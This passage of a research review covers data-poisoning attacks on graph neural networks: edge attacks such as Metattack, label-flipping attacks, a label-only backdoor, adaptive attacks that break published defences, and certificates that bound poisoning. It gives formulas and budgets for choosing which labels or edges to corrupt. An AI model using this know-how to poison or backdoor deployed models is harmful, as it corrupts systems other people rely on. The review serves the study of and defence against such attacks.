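STRG, a defence designed by Li and colleagues, provides further evidence that when labels are scarce, the damage lies in training. It first trains a network on the papers' words alone. It then trains a GCN on the 80 papers per class that this network classifies most confidently, using the network's predictions as labels. The GCN still makes its own predictions on the poisoned graph. After Metattack had changed 20% of Citeseer's edges, the GCN trained this way scored 76.1%, compared with 56.3% for an ordinary GCN. Metattack wasn't designed to overcome STRG, so the result doesn't show that the defence would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

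### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zügner and Günnemann found that a quarter of the edges could change with almost no effect on a fixed GCN. Erdogan and colleagues lowered a fixed GCN's accuracy by 37 points by changing a twentieth of the edges. These results are compatible because Metattack chose the edges in the first experiment for their effect on training, while PR-BCD chose those in the second to fool the fixed model. The fixed-weight results on Cora in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* show the same contrast. Nettack, which is also designed to fool a fixed model, lowered accuracy on its targets by 59 points, while Metattack lowered accuracy on the whole test set by only two points.

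The budgets are also more similar than they appear as percentages. The next table shows the number of changes per labelled node and per test node.

| Experiment | Changes | Per labelled node | Per test node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann, Cora-ML | 1,995 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Erdogan and colleagues, Cora | 264 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Erdogan and colleagues, Citeseer | 228 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Erdogan and colleagues, PubMed | 2,216 | 37 | 1.1 |

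The attackers' budget, relative to the size of the test set, was about the same in all four experiments, so it can't explain why the fixed model withstood the attack in one and failed in the others. The number of changes per labelled node varied much more and may explain part of the difference in poisoning. Li and colleagues' results support this. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, Metattack lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when each class had 20 labelled nodes, but by 7.2 points when 10% of all nodes had labels. On Citeseer, the losses were 17.7 and 3.5 points. The two splits also have different test nodes, so the number of labels may not explain the whole gap.

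The harder conflict concerns poisoned weights and clean links. In Zügner and Günnemann's test, poisoned weights lost 33 points on the clean graph. In the inductive test on Cora, where the attacker could not alter the new nodes' links before training, poisoning cost only seven. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The budget may have been too small. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges, Metattack raised a retrained GCN's error rate by only eight points, close to the inductive loss on Cora.
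- The bad weights may be specific to the nodes that the attacker had in mind. Metattack optimised its changes for the same unlabelled nodes on which Zügner and Günnemann later tested the weights. An attacker who has never seen the test nodes has to aim at others, such as the validation nodes, as Erdogan and colleagues suggest.
- In the transductive runs on Cora and Citeseer, much of the "poisoning" damage may have come from edges at the test nodes themselves. With only 271 test nodes in Cora, the attacker could afford nearly one change for each. This would explain why poisoning and test-time attacks did similar damage there, and why poisoning became so much weaker when the test nodes arrived later.

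The last explanation is unlikely to account for the PubMed result. A test-time attacker with the same budget lowered the GCN's accuracy only to 0.41, so a drop to 0.12 probably requires bad weights, unless PR-BCD missed a much better test-time attack.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Erdogan and colleagues didn't report how their poisoned weights perform on the clean graph. Adding that measurement, along with a group of nodes that the attacker never sees, would test all three explanations:

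1. Set aside a tenth of Cora's nodes and hide them from both the attacker and the training. Among the rest, choose a test set for the attacker to aim at.
2. Compute the changes with Metattack, with the training-aware PR-BCD and with the test-time PR-BCD, using budgets of 5% and 25%. Repeat this with 20 labelled nodes per class and with 10% of all nodes labelled, and with small and large test sets.
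3. Train several GCNs on each changed graph and several on the clean one, from different random starts. Run all of them on both graphs and record their accuracy on the test set.
4. Add the hidden nodes with their original links, and measure each model's accuracy on them too.

If accuracy recovers when the poisoned weights are used on the clean graph, the attacker's edges did their damage mainly at prediction time. If the weights fail on the test set but work on the hidden nodes, the attack produced weights that are bad mainly for its intended targets. If they fail on both, the poison damaged the model in general, and comparing the two budgets would show whether 5% was too little. The experiment would not take much computing. In Li and colleagues' timings, Metattack needed about two minutes to change 5% of Citeseer's edges, and PGD needed seven seconds.

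## Poisoning the labels: an attack with no test-time counterpart

If an attacker changes only the labels, any damage to a GCN must be in its weights. A GCN computes its predictions from the edges, the features and the weights, and the labels appear only in the training loss. Changing a label after training therefore doesn't affect the predictions. An attacker who froze the weights, as Nettack does, would calculate that changing any label has zero effect. An experimenter also doesn't need to swap clean and poisoned weights to locate the damage, because the model makes its predictions on the clean graph.

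In 2019, Liu and colleagues concentrated on this kind of attack. Their main target was label propagation, which uses no neural network, rather than a GCN.

### How label propagation makes predictions

Label propagation can work without a ready-made graph. In the version that Liu and colleagues attack, every pair of examples gets a similarity computed from their features,

$$S_{ij} = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2\big),$$

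where a larger $\gamma$ makes the similarity fall faster with distance. The labelled examples keep their labels, which are $+1$ or $-1$ when there are two classes. The method then chooses values $\hat y$ for the unlabelled examples that minimise

$$\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(\hat y_i - \hat y_j)^2,$$

so that similar examples get similar values. At the minimum, each unlabelled example's value is the weighted average of all the others. Solving these equations together gives

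$$\hat y_u = K y_l, \qquad K = (D_{uu} - S_{uu})^{-1} S_{ul}.$$

The subscripts $l$ and $u$ denote the labelled and unlabelled examples, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the row sums of $S$. The entries of $K$ are nonnegative and each row sums to one, so $K_{ij}$ is the weight of label $j$ in prediction $i$. The sign of $\hat y_i$ gives the predicted class.

Suppose three unlabelled nodes each link with weight 1 to a node labelled $+1$ and with weight 0.1 to a node labelled $-1$. The first label has a share of $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$ in each prediction and the second a share of 0.09, so each node's predicted value is $0.91 - 0.09 = 0.82$. If the attacker flips the first label, all three values become $-1$, although the attacker has not changed any test node. Flipping only the second label would raise all three values to $+1$ and leave the predicted classes unchanged.

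Label propagation has no weights to train. It computes its predictions directly from the labels, so training and prediction are a single calculation. The attacker therefore doesn't have to simulate training, which is the hardest part of poisoning a GCN. Metattack has to simulate 100 training steps for every edge it changes, whereas with label propagation one multiplication by $K$ gives the exact outcome for any set of labels.

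### Changing numbers and flipping classes

Liu and colleagues write all their attacks as one problem:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\Delta}\ \tfrac12\,\big\lVert g\big(K_\Delta(y_l + \delta)\big) - h \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the labels, and $\Delta$ is the change to the labelled examples' features. Changing the features alters the similarities, so $K$ becomes $K_\Delta$. The vector $h$ holds the true labels of the unlabelled examples, or the attacker's estimates of them. The function $g$ returns its input unchanged in regression, where the labels are quantities such as prices, and returns its sign in classification. Each attack changes either labels or features, within a budget.

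For label changes in regression, the budget is a maximum length $d_{\max}$ for $\delta$. Expanding the square and dropping the constant gives

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le d_{\max}}\ -\tfrac12\,\delta^\top K^\top K\,\delta + b^\top\delta, \qquad b = K^\top(y_u - \hat y_u).$$

Minimising a quadratic function inside a ball is called a trust-region problem. This one is not convex, because the function curves downwards, so a search could stop at a point on the surface that is only locally best. Liu and colleagues start with a short step in the direction $-b$, follow the gradient until they reach the surface, and then continue along the surface. They prove that this finds the best solution, except in the rare case where $b$ has no component in the direction of strongest curvature.

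If the attacker uses the model's own predictions in place of the true labels, $b$ is zero and the best $\delta$ has a closed form. It is the direction that $K$ stretches most, scaled to length $d_{\max}$. In the three-node example, that direction is proportional to $(1, 0.1)$, so nearly the whole budget goes to the first label.

In classification, the attacker can only flip labels, which makes the problem combinatorial. There are about $2 \times 10^{57}$ ways to flip 30 labels out of 1,000. A greedy search repeatedly flips whichever label adds the most errors, so, as with edges, it can miss flips that work only in combination. Suppose four unlabelled examples each depend on labels $a$ and $b$, with a share of 0.48 each, and on a third label with a share of 0.04. All three labels are $+1$. Flipping $a$ alone lowers the four values to 0.04, which is still the right class, while flipping both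 $a$ and $b$ makes all four wrong. If two other examples each depend on a single label of their own, a greedy attacker with two flips will flip those two labels and cause two errors instead of four.

The probabilistic solver gives every label $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_z\Big[\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \tanh\big(K(y_l \odot z)\big) - h\big\rVert^2\Big] - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\pi\rVert^2.$$

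The random vector $z$ has the entry $-1$ where a label flips and $+1$ elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To obtain gradients, the solver replaces these two discrete values with a random value that varies smoothly between them. After solving, the attacker flips the labels with the highest probabilities of flipping. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the fall from 1 to 0.04 counts as progress under the smooth $\tanh$ but would not change a count of errors. Some random draws also flip both labels at once.

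Liu and colleagues compared the two searches on rcv1, a collection of news articles, using 1,000 labels. The greedy search often got stuck at larger budgets, where the probabilistic solver did more damage.

### A handful of flips

In distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens in the MNIST collection, flipping three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46% to 50%, the same as guessing. The paper's abstract reports a similar result from two flips when 50 examples are labeled. Flipping random labels, or those of the examples with the most connections, reduced accuracy much less. A few labels must therefore account for very large shares of the predictions, and counting connections doesn't identify them.

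The method becomes more robust as the number of labels grows, because the correct labels can outweigh the flipped ones. Even with 1,000 labels, though, the attacker needed to flip only five (0.5%) to bring MNIST accuracy down to about 50%, and about 30 (3%) to do the same on rcv1.

Hiding the true test labels offers no protection. In both classification tasks, an attacker who used predicted labels chose the same flips as one who knew the true labels, except in the single-flip case on rcv1. This is unsurprising for MNIST, where the predictions were more than 98% accurate. The attacker also does not need the exact value of $\gamma$. In a regression task, guessing one eighth of the true value reduced the error caused by the attack only from 0.223 to 0.218, although guessing too high weakened the attack more.

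*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (Franci, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) presents a simpler way to choose which labels to flip. It ranks labelled examples by their direct influence on unlabelled ones, ignoring influence that passes through intermediate examples. The ranking needs neither the true test labels nor predictions of them. Across three classification problems, the attack increased the error rate by 50% more on average than Liu and colleagues' attack did, and ran 2 to 74 times faster. The same ranking can help a defender decide which labels to check. Correcting a third of the poisoned labels, chosen by influence, removed half the damage.

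### From label propagation to GCNs

A GCN's predictions have no closed form in terms of its training labels, so attackers have used simpler models that do. LafAK, an attack from 2020, removes the ReLU from a two-layer GCN, as Nettack does, and replaces its training with a regression that has an exact solution. *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022) uses label propagation instead. Its attack, MG, computes how strongly each label affects the error of label propagation and changes the most influential ones. The victim then trains a GCN on the changed labels. A version of MG that uses only the nodes' features, not their links, worked about as well as the others.

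Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, show that the tests behind such attacks were unreliable because they did not allow for what a competent defender would do. They identify six flaws:

- The validation set was much larger than the training set. On Cora-ML it had 500 labelled nodes, compared with 140 for training, and a real defender would train on the larger set.
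- Papers did not report how much results varied between random splits.
- They tested only undefended models.
- Every class had the same number of labels. In a random sample, the common classes have more labels, which makes it harder to corrupt them.
- Nobody tuned the model after the attack.
- The attacker left the validation labels clean.

Correcting the fourth and fifth flaws helps the defender. The choice of split alone changed the results of some attacks by up to 17 percentage points. Once Lingam and colleagues had tuned the GCN, MG did no more damage than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15% of the labels. The sixth flaw had worked against the attacker, because clean validation labels help keep a model from fitting the poisoned ones. A defender who had such labels could train on them, and a GCN trained on only 20 clean labels per class reached 85.3% on Cora-ML.

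Together, the corrections made LafAK look about nine points weaker on Cora-ML, averaged over several models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, reports a difference of up to 19 points on the same graph.

### Stronger attacks on GCN labels

The flawed tests had overstated the old attacks, but stronger ones were possible. Lingam and colleagues' best attack on average, SGC-BIN, uses the same linear model as LafAK. If $\hat X = \hat A^2 X$ holds the features after two rounds of neighbourhood sums, and $H$ has a row for each labelled node with a one in the column of its class, the surrogate's predictions are

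$$\hat Y_u = QH, \qquad Q = \hat X_u\big(\hat X_l^\top \hat X_l + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\hat X_l^\top.$$

This has the same form as label propagation, with $Q$ in place of $K$. Lingam and colleagues then minimise the total score that the test nodes give to their true classes, instead of counting errors. Changing label $j$ from class $a$ to class $b$ changes that total by

$$c_j = \sum_{i:\,y_i=b} Q_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i=a} Q_{ij},$$

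where $i$ runs over the test nodes. These effects simply add up, so the attacker can flip the labels with the most negative $c_j$ and be sure that no other choice is better for the surrogate. With the shares from the three-node example in place of $Q$, the first label has $c = -2.73$ and the second $c = +0.27$, so the attacker would flip only the first. The price of this simplicity is that a flip can score well by lowering values that are already on the wrong side, or that never cross over.

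They also built a meta attack, which unrolls a GCN's training as Metattack does. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, in percent, first under the old test and then under the corrected one.

| Attack | 5% of labels | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC-BIN | 66.8 → 76.6 | 60.8 → 69.5 | 49.1 → 55.6 |
| Meta attack | 61.8 → 79.8 | 59.5 → 73.4 | 50.3 → 61.6 |
| LafAK | 66.4 → 76.4 | 67.3 → 74.0 | 55.9 → 63.5 |
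| Label propagation attack of 2019 | not given → 80.5 | not given → 76.4 | not given → 63.1 |

Every attack with figures for both tests looks weaker under the corrected one. The meta attack weakens most, falling from first place to third at the smallest budget. Differentiating through a GCN's training gave attackers a clear advantage on citation graphs when they changed edges, but for labels a crude model with an exact solution works better. Training still matters, since the linear attack also recomputes the surrogate's weights for every set of labels, using a formula instead of simulating the training.

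The last row shows that the method of Liu and colleagues transfers to GCNs, though they never tested it on one. At a budget of 20%, it did as much damage as LafAK, which was designed for GCNs. On OGB-arXiv, it was slightly stronger than SGC-BIN when 3% of the labels were changed, leaving accuracy at 60.6% compared with 62.2%. At 5%, SGC-BIN was much stronger, leaving accuracy at 48.2% compared with 55.6% for Liu and colleagues' method.

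"BIN" stands for binary, because the attack only flips labels between two classes, such as the two most common ones. This restriction usually helps the attacker, even though an unrestricted attacker could choose the same flips. Lingam and colleagues found that unrestricted attacks adapt too closely to the surrogate. At a 30% budget, replacing the surrogate's loss with the one that GCNs normally use raised accuracy by 9.9 points under the unrestricted attack, but lowered it by 2.2 points under the binary one. They also proved that random flips do the most harm when they always move a class's labels to the same wrong class, because errors spread over many classes partly cancel.

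An attacker needs little information to use SGC-BIN, which works almost as well with predicted test labels as with true ones. An attacker who doesn't know the links can build a substitute graph by joining papers with similar words. On Cora-ML, SGC-BIN with this substitute was about as strong as LafAK with the real graph. The flips are also hard to spot from the graph as a whole. Flipping 5% of Cora-ML's labels lowered the share of links between papers of the same class only from 82% to 80%, because most papers have no label to flip.

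Flipping a single label can matter when labels are very scarce. On a 93-node piece of Cora-ML with 19 training labels, Lingam and colleagues tried every possible single flip and found that the worst one lowered a GCN's average accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) reports a flip that reduces accuracy by 50% on the Karate Club network, a tiny graph of friendships. Neither result carries over to larger graphs such as Cora-ML, where flipping 5% of the labels lowers a tuned GCN's accuracy by only a few points.

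Simple attacks still work about as well as more complex ones in some settings. On CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes, giving random wrong labels to the 5% of labelled nodes with the most links was as effective as Lingam and colleagues' best attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same tactic against GNNs that add noise to users' data to protect their privacy.

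### A defence that flips labels too

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, October 2026) presents a defence called CoLAT. CoLAT trains a second network to place linked nodes close together if their labels agree and further apart if they don't. Nodes whose labels fit badly with their neighbours' get a high score. In each round, CoLAT gives each of the highest-scoring nodes the label that the classifier currently ranks as least likely for it, then trains the classifier on the result.

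They tested it against two of Lingam and colleagues' attacks. NTK is a binary attack whose surrogate imitates an extremely wide GCN, and SMulti may use all the classes. These are the accuracies on Cora-ML, in percent:

| Training | No attack | NTK, 10% | NTK, 30% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 82.7 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| CoLAT | 83.8 | 77.7 | 53.4 | 78.8 | 67.4 |

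At the largest budget, SMulti cut the undefended GCN's accuracy by more than half. NTK was the stronger of the two at that budget on Citeseer and PubMed, so binary flips tend to be more effective, but not always.

In one run of CoLAT on Cora-ML, the attacker had poisoned 28 labels. CoLAT restored ten of them, moved seven to another wrong class, and flipped 13 labels that had been correct. By that count, 31 labels were wrong afterwards, three more than before, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. Accuracy evidently depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many, and CoLAT breaks up the set the attacker chose.

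CoLAT relies on homophily. On Actor, where links are only weakly related to class, it helped slightly against SMulti and not at all against NTK. The attacks also targeted surrogate models, so an attacker who planned for CoLAT might do better. Its results on OGB-arXiv are hard to judge because Bissessur and colleagues had to cut the graph into pieces to run the attacks. At a 5% budget, these attacks left an undefended GCN with 68% to 70% accuracy, while SGC-BIN had brought one down to 48.2%.

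### Labels as half of an attack

Poisoned labels can also prepare a model for a later attack on its input. Dai and Sun (2024), in *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only*, plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. For the trigger, they pick the features most typical of a target class. They then find nodes of other classes that also have these features and relabel them as the target class, so the GCN learns to associate the features with that class even more strongly. After training, the attacker sets the same features to their highest value in any node they want the GCN to misclassify. The attack succeeded in up to 99% of cases with fewer than 5% of the labels poisoned, and accuracy on ordinary nodes hardly changed.

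The second step is a test-time attack, and it may account for part of the success. The trigger consists of features that already indicate the target class, so some of these changes could also make a GCN trained on correct labels predict that class. Measuring how often this happens would show how much the poisoned labels add to the attack's success rate.

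## Is poisoning still the less studied problem?

In 2019, Liu, Si and colleagues presented their paper as the first to poison graph-based semi-supervised learning. Researchers have since published many poisoning attacks, and they test defences against poisoning about as often as against test-time attacks. Research on poisoning is still clearly behind in one area, proofs that no attack within a given budget can succeed.

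### Counting the attacks

Sun and colleagues first published their survey in 2018 and later extended it to attacks from 2020. They write that "most existing works are poisoning attacks", whereas Liu, Si and colleagues had classed every attack on GCNs that they discussed as a test-time attack. Sun and colleagues give no count, but they attribute the prevalence of poisoning to most papers studying transductive node classification, where the model is assumed to be retrained after the attacker changes the data.

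The survey applies the definition by timing rather loosely. A transductive dataset doesn't show that anyone retrained a model on it. Dai and colleagues attacked GCNs on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed and kept the weights fixed. The survey's claim may still be right for its period, since the Nettack experiments and many later ones involved retraining.

Far fewer attacks count as poisoning if a poisoning attack must account for training. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* uses six attacks on the links of a graph and classes them all as poisoning. Three (Nettack, SGA and NAG-R) target single nodes, and three (Metattack, DICE and PGA) target the whole graph. Going by the study's descriptions, only Metattack differentiates through training, and DICE doesn't use a model at all.

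Training-aware attacks are no longer rare. Metattack has several successors, and there are also training-aware attacks that poison labels. Sun and colleagues suggest that meaningful studies of global attacks mostly concern fixed models, because poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere is easier to detect, but Metattack and its successors are exceptions.

Poisoning is no longer the less studied problem in general, but it still is for attacks that target a single node and take the training into account. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues and the study of language models all retrain on changes that the attacker computed without simulating the training.

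### Backdoors

A backdoor is poisoning under either definition, because the model has to learn it during training. In the attacks that Sun and colleagues describe, the trigger is often a small subgraph with a distinctive pattern. The attacker changes the labels that go with this pattern in the training data, so the GNN learns to associate the pattern with the wrong class. The model's accuracy on clean data hardly changes, so testing it on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

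The survey covers two such attacks, both from 2020. Like Dai and Sun's label-only backdoor, described above, they also require the attacker to put the trigger into the model's input at test time.

### Defences and the attacks built to break them

Researchers have not neglected poisoning when testing defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven for close study, usually the most cited in each category. The table shows how each defence's developers originally tested it, although Mujkanovic and colleagues sometimes had to infer this.

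| Defence | How it works | Original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Test-time |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix | Poisoning |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data | Poisoning |
| GNNGuard | Gives little weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Poisoning |
| ProGNN | Adjusts the graph while it trains | Both |
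| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Both |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted sum with a kind of median | Both |

Six of the seven defences had been tested against poisoning, but only four against test-time attacks. Most of these tests were weak. Researchers usually used Nettack or Metattack to compute changes against an undefended, simplified GCN, then applied those changes to the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead designed adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence.

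SVD-GCN shows how much this can matter. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its $r$ strongest eigenvectors. Many of Nettack's edges disappear in the approximation, so an attacker who uses Nettack wastes much of the budget. Following the gradient doesn't help either, because the gradient of the approximation is unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each new edge would survive. If $v_{ki}$ is the entry for node $i$ in the $k$-th eigenvector, their estimate for an edge between $i$ and $j$ is

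$$W_{ij} = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{r}\big(v_{ki}^2 + v_{kj}^2\big).$$

An edge with $W_{ij}=0.9$ keeps almost all its weight, while one with $W_{ij}=0.05$ loses nearly all of it. During the search, the attacker keeps the approximation of the clean graph fixed and adds each change multiplied by its $W_{ij}$, which gives usable gradients. The final test uses the real defence. On Cora-ML, poisoning 2.5% of the edges (about 200) reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24%. A test-time attack with 5% of the edges reduced it to 9%, which is worse than random guessing among the seven classes.

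To compare defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges, using the strongest attack for each number. For global attacks, they scored each defence by the area between this curve and the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the graph. The score is zero for a model that does no better than that network and 100% for one that makes no mistakes. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

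On average, these scores were 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN tuned by Mujkanovic and colleagues. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings. These results cover both poisoning and test-time attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer.

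The work needed to break a defence varied. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to avoid edges that the defence would remove. SVD-GCN took three days. The attack on ProGNN required many tricks. To unroll ProGNN's training, Mujkanovic and colleagues left out a loss term that they couldn't differentiate.

Ten of the 49 defences use adversarial training or similar methods, and Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded them all, partly for reasons specific to poisoning. Adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from, but after poisoning the defender has only the attacker's version. Training the model to withstand small changes to that version might even reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also require differentiating through a training procedure that itself contains many attacks, which takes a lot of computation. The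 later work of Gosch, Geisler and colleagues on adversarial training, discussed above, concerns test-time attacks, so it doesn't fill this gap.

More recent defences have often had easier tests than these seven. The tests of STRG and CoLAT, the two defences against poisoning described earlier, used attacks that didn't account for the defence. Researchers study defences against poisoning a good deal, but they still know little about how well those defences would withstand an attacker who had prepared for them.

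### GNNs that use language models

A language model can turn a paper's text into numbers that capture more of its meaning than a list of its words does. A GNN can use these numbers as the paper's features. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tests whether this makes the GNN harder to poison.

The researchers combined eight ways of producing such features with three GNNs (a GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), giving 24 models to attack. One of the eight, TAPE, has GPT-3.5 write explanations of each text and then uses a smaller language model to turn both into numbers. Another, E5-Large, converts the text directly. The baseline used simpler features such as word counts.

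Besides the six attacks on links, three attacks changed the training texts: one added typos, one replaced words, and one, MAYA, mainly rewrote sentences. The attacker had the graph, the texts and some labels, but didn't know which model the victim would train. The datasets were Cora, PubMed, part of an Amazon product graph, and part of a citation graph of computer-science papers from 2023 or later. The last one matters because the older datasets may have been in a language model's own training data.

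The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, in percent.

| Dataset | Simple features | TAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 → 74.6 | 81.7 → 78.0 |
| PubMed | 86.2 → 74.1 | 93.1 → 84.9 |
| Amazon products | 66.0 → 63.8 | 85.9 → 84.3 |
| Recent papers | 57.7 → 51.0 | 74.5 → 71.3 |

TAPE lost less accuracy on all four graphs, but much of its lead existed before the attack. On the product graph, it was 19.9 percentage points ahead on clean data and 20.5 points ahead after the poisoning. The researchers also report each model's loss as a share of its clean accuracy, which is a fairer measure of robustness. On Cora, the loss was 7.9% for the simple features and 4.6% for TAPE.

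For attacks on single nodes, the researchers picked targets with more than ten links. After Nettack made five changes, the GCN with simple features classified 58.2% of the targets correctly on Cora and 70.9% on PubMed. The best of the eight alternatives scored 67.6% and 84.8%. But a language model didn't always help. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the GCN lost 31.9% of its accuracy on the Cora targets, compared with 32.0% with simple features.

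The researchers conclude that language models make GNNs considerably more robust to poisoning, mainly because of how the two kinds of model work together and not because of leaked test data. To check for leakage, they included test examples in the data used to adapt E5-Large. This raised accuracy under attack, but the relative loss in accuracy stayed roughly the same. The advantage over simple features also remained when the adaptation data contained no test examples.

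The attacks may have been too mild to support such a broad conclusion. Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges but lowered the baseline's score by only 6.4 points. In the two studies compared earlier, changing the same share of Cora's edges lowered a GCN's score by more than three times as much. The attacker also did not try to exploit the language model when choosing which edges to change.

The results for changed texts are less favourable to language models than the researchers suggest. On PubMed, six of the eight language models made the GCN lose a larger share of its accuracy under MAYA than simple features did. The loss was 4.7% with E5-Large, compared with 0.8% with simple features. When the researchers combined MAYA with Metattack, accuracy on PubMed fell from 84.7% to 77.1% with E5-Large, but only from 74.1% to 73.4% with simple features. This shrank E5-Large's lead from 10.6 points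 to 3.7, so an attacker who can change both links and texts may remove much of the benefit of using a language model.

The study also proposes a defence that removes an edge if the language model gives its two ends dissimilar features. After Metattack on PubMed, this raised TAPE's accuracy from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above its accuracy on the clean graph. The filter probably also removed some genuine but misleading citations. But Jaccard-GCN works on the same principle, and Mujkanovic and colleagues got past it by choosing only edges that its filter would keep. Nobody ran a similar attack on the new defence. The attack would have fewer edges to choose from, so it might do less damage, but the result doesn't show how much less.

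### What a certificate against poisoning must prove

If every known attack on a model fails, a better attack may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a given budget. Against a test-time attack, it has to show that the prediction for node $v$ stays the same on every permitted graph:

$$f_{\theta_0}(\hat G)_v = f_{\theta_0}(G)_v \quad \text{for all } \hat G \in \Phi(G).$$

The weights $\theta_0$ are the same on both sides, so the proof concerns one known function. Against poisoning, the certificate has to show that

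$$f_{\theta^*(\hat G)}(\hat G)_v = f_{\theta^*(G)}(G)_v \quad \text{for all } \hat G \in \Phi(G),$$

where $\theta^*(\hat G)$ stands for the weights that training produces on $\hat G$. Every permitted change can lead to a different model, and the proof has to cover all of them. In their 2026 work on certificates, Gosch and colleagues use 843 training labels for Cora-ML. An attacker who flips exactly five of them can produce about $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ different training sets. Nobody can train a GCN on each one, and no simple formula gives the weights that training would produce.

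Gosch and colleagues describe certificates against test-time attacks as well researched, for graphs and other data, but call certified robustness to poisoning "largely underexplored". A few poisoning certificates existed before theirs. One covers attackers who add nodes, but not those who change labels or edges. Another, PGNNCert, covers changes to edges, nodes and features. When Gosch and colleagues tested its guarantees against edge changes, its certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. Edge changes can't affect such a network, so the certificate offered no practical benefit.

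### Splitting the data and taking a vote

One way to avoid analysing training is to limit how many models a poisoned item can reach. Levine and Feizi introduced this method for images in 2021, and Gosch and colleagues adapted it to graphs. For poisoned labels, it works as follows:

1. Divide the training labels into $k$ separate parts. A fixed rule assigns each label to a part according to the features of its node, which the attacker can't change.
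2. Train one GNN on each part. Training must be deterministic, so that the same data always gives the same model.
3. Let all $k$ GNNs predict the class of a node, and choose the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Flipping a label changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. It doesn't matter how badly that GNN then behaves. In the worst case, its vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction can't change as long as the number of flips $r$ satisfies

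$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf 1[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ equals one if $c'$ would win a tie and zero otherwise.

Suppose 80 GNNs vote, with 50 votes for class 3, 20 for class 1 and the other ten spread over other classes. The bound is $(50-21)/2$, rounded down, which is 14. After 14 flips, class 3 still wins by at least 36 votes to 34. After 15, the vote could be tied at 35, and class 1 would win the tie.

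The same method works for edges. The features of an edge's two end nodes determine which part it goes into, so adding or removing an edge affects only one GNN, and moving an edge counts as two changes. If each GNN also makes its predictions using only its own share of the edges, the guarantee covers the damage an edge does both to the weights and at prediction time.

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes for which the vote is correct and provably can't change within the budget. The guarantee can't cover more than $k/2$ changes, even if all the GNNs agree, so a useful certificate needs many parts.

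### Why the vote fails on sparse graphs

Image datasets are usually large enough to divide. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can be split into 1,000 parts of about 50 images each. The vote then has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels.

Cora-ML has far fewer labels. Gosch and colleagues divided its 843 training labels into 80 parts, which left each GCN with about ten labels for seven classes. The vote's accuracy on clean data fell to about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, it was just over 20%. Many parts have no examples of some classes, so the GCNs trained on them can't learn those classes.

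Splitting the edges leaves each GNN with all the labels but few links between papers. With 50 parts, each GNN has only about 160 edges for 2,810 papers, so most papers have no links and the GNN has to rely on their words. Beyond about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a network that ignores the graph, which scored 74.0% on Cora-ML.

### Adding labels and edges to each part

Gosch and colleagues' method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data separately within each part. For labels, it starts with a form of label propagation, the method that Liu, Si and colleagues had attacked in 2019. Let $Y$ be a matrix with a one for the class of each labelled node in the part and zeros elsewhere, and let $\bar A$ be the adjacency matrix weighted by degree, without links from nodes to themselves. Starting from $S^{(0)}=Y$, the method repeats

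$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \bar A S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha)Y$$

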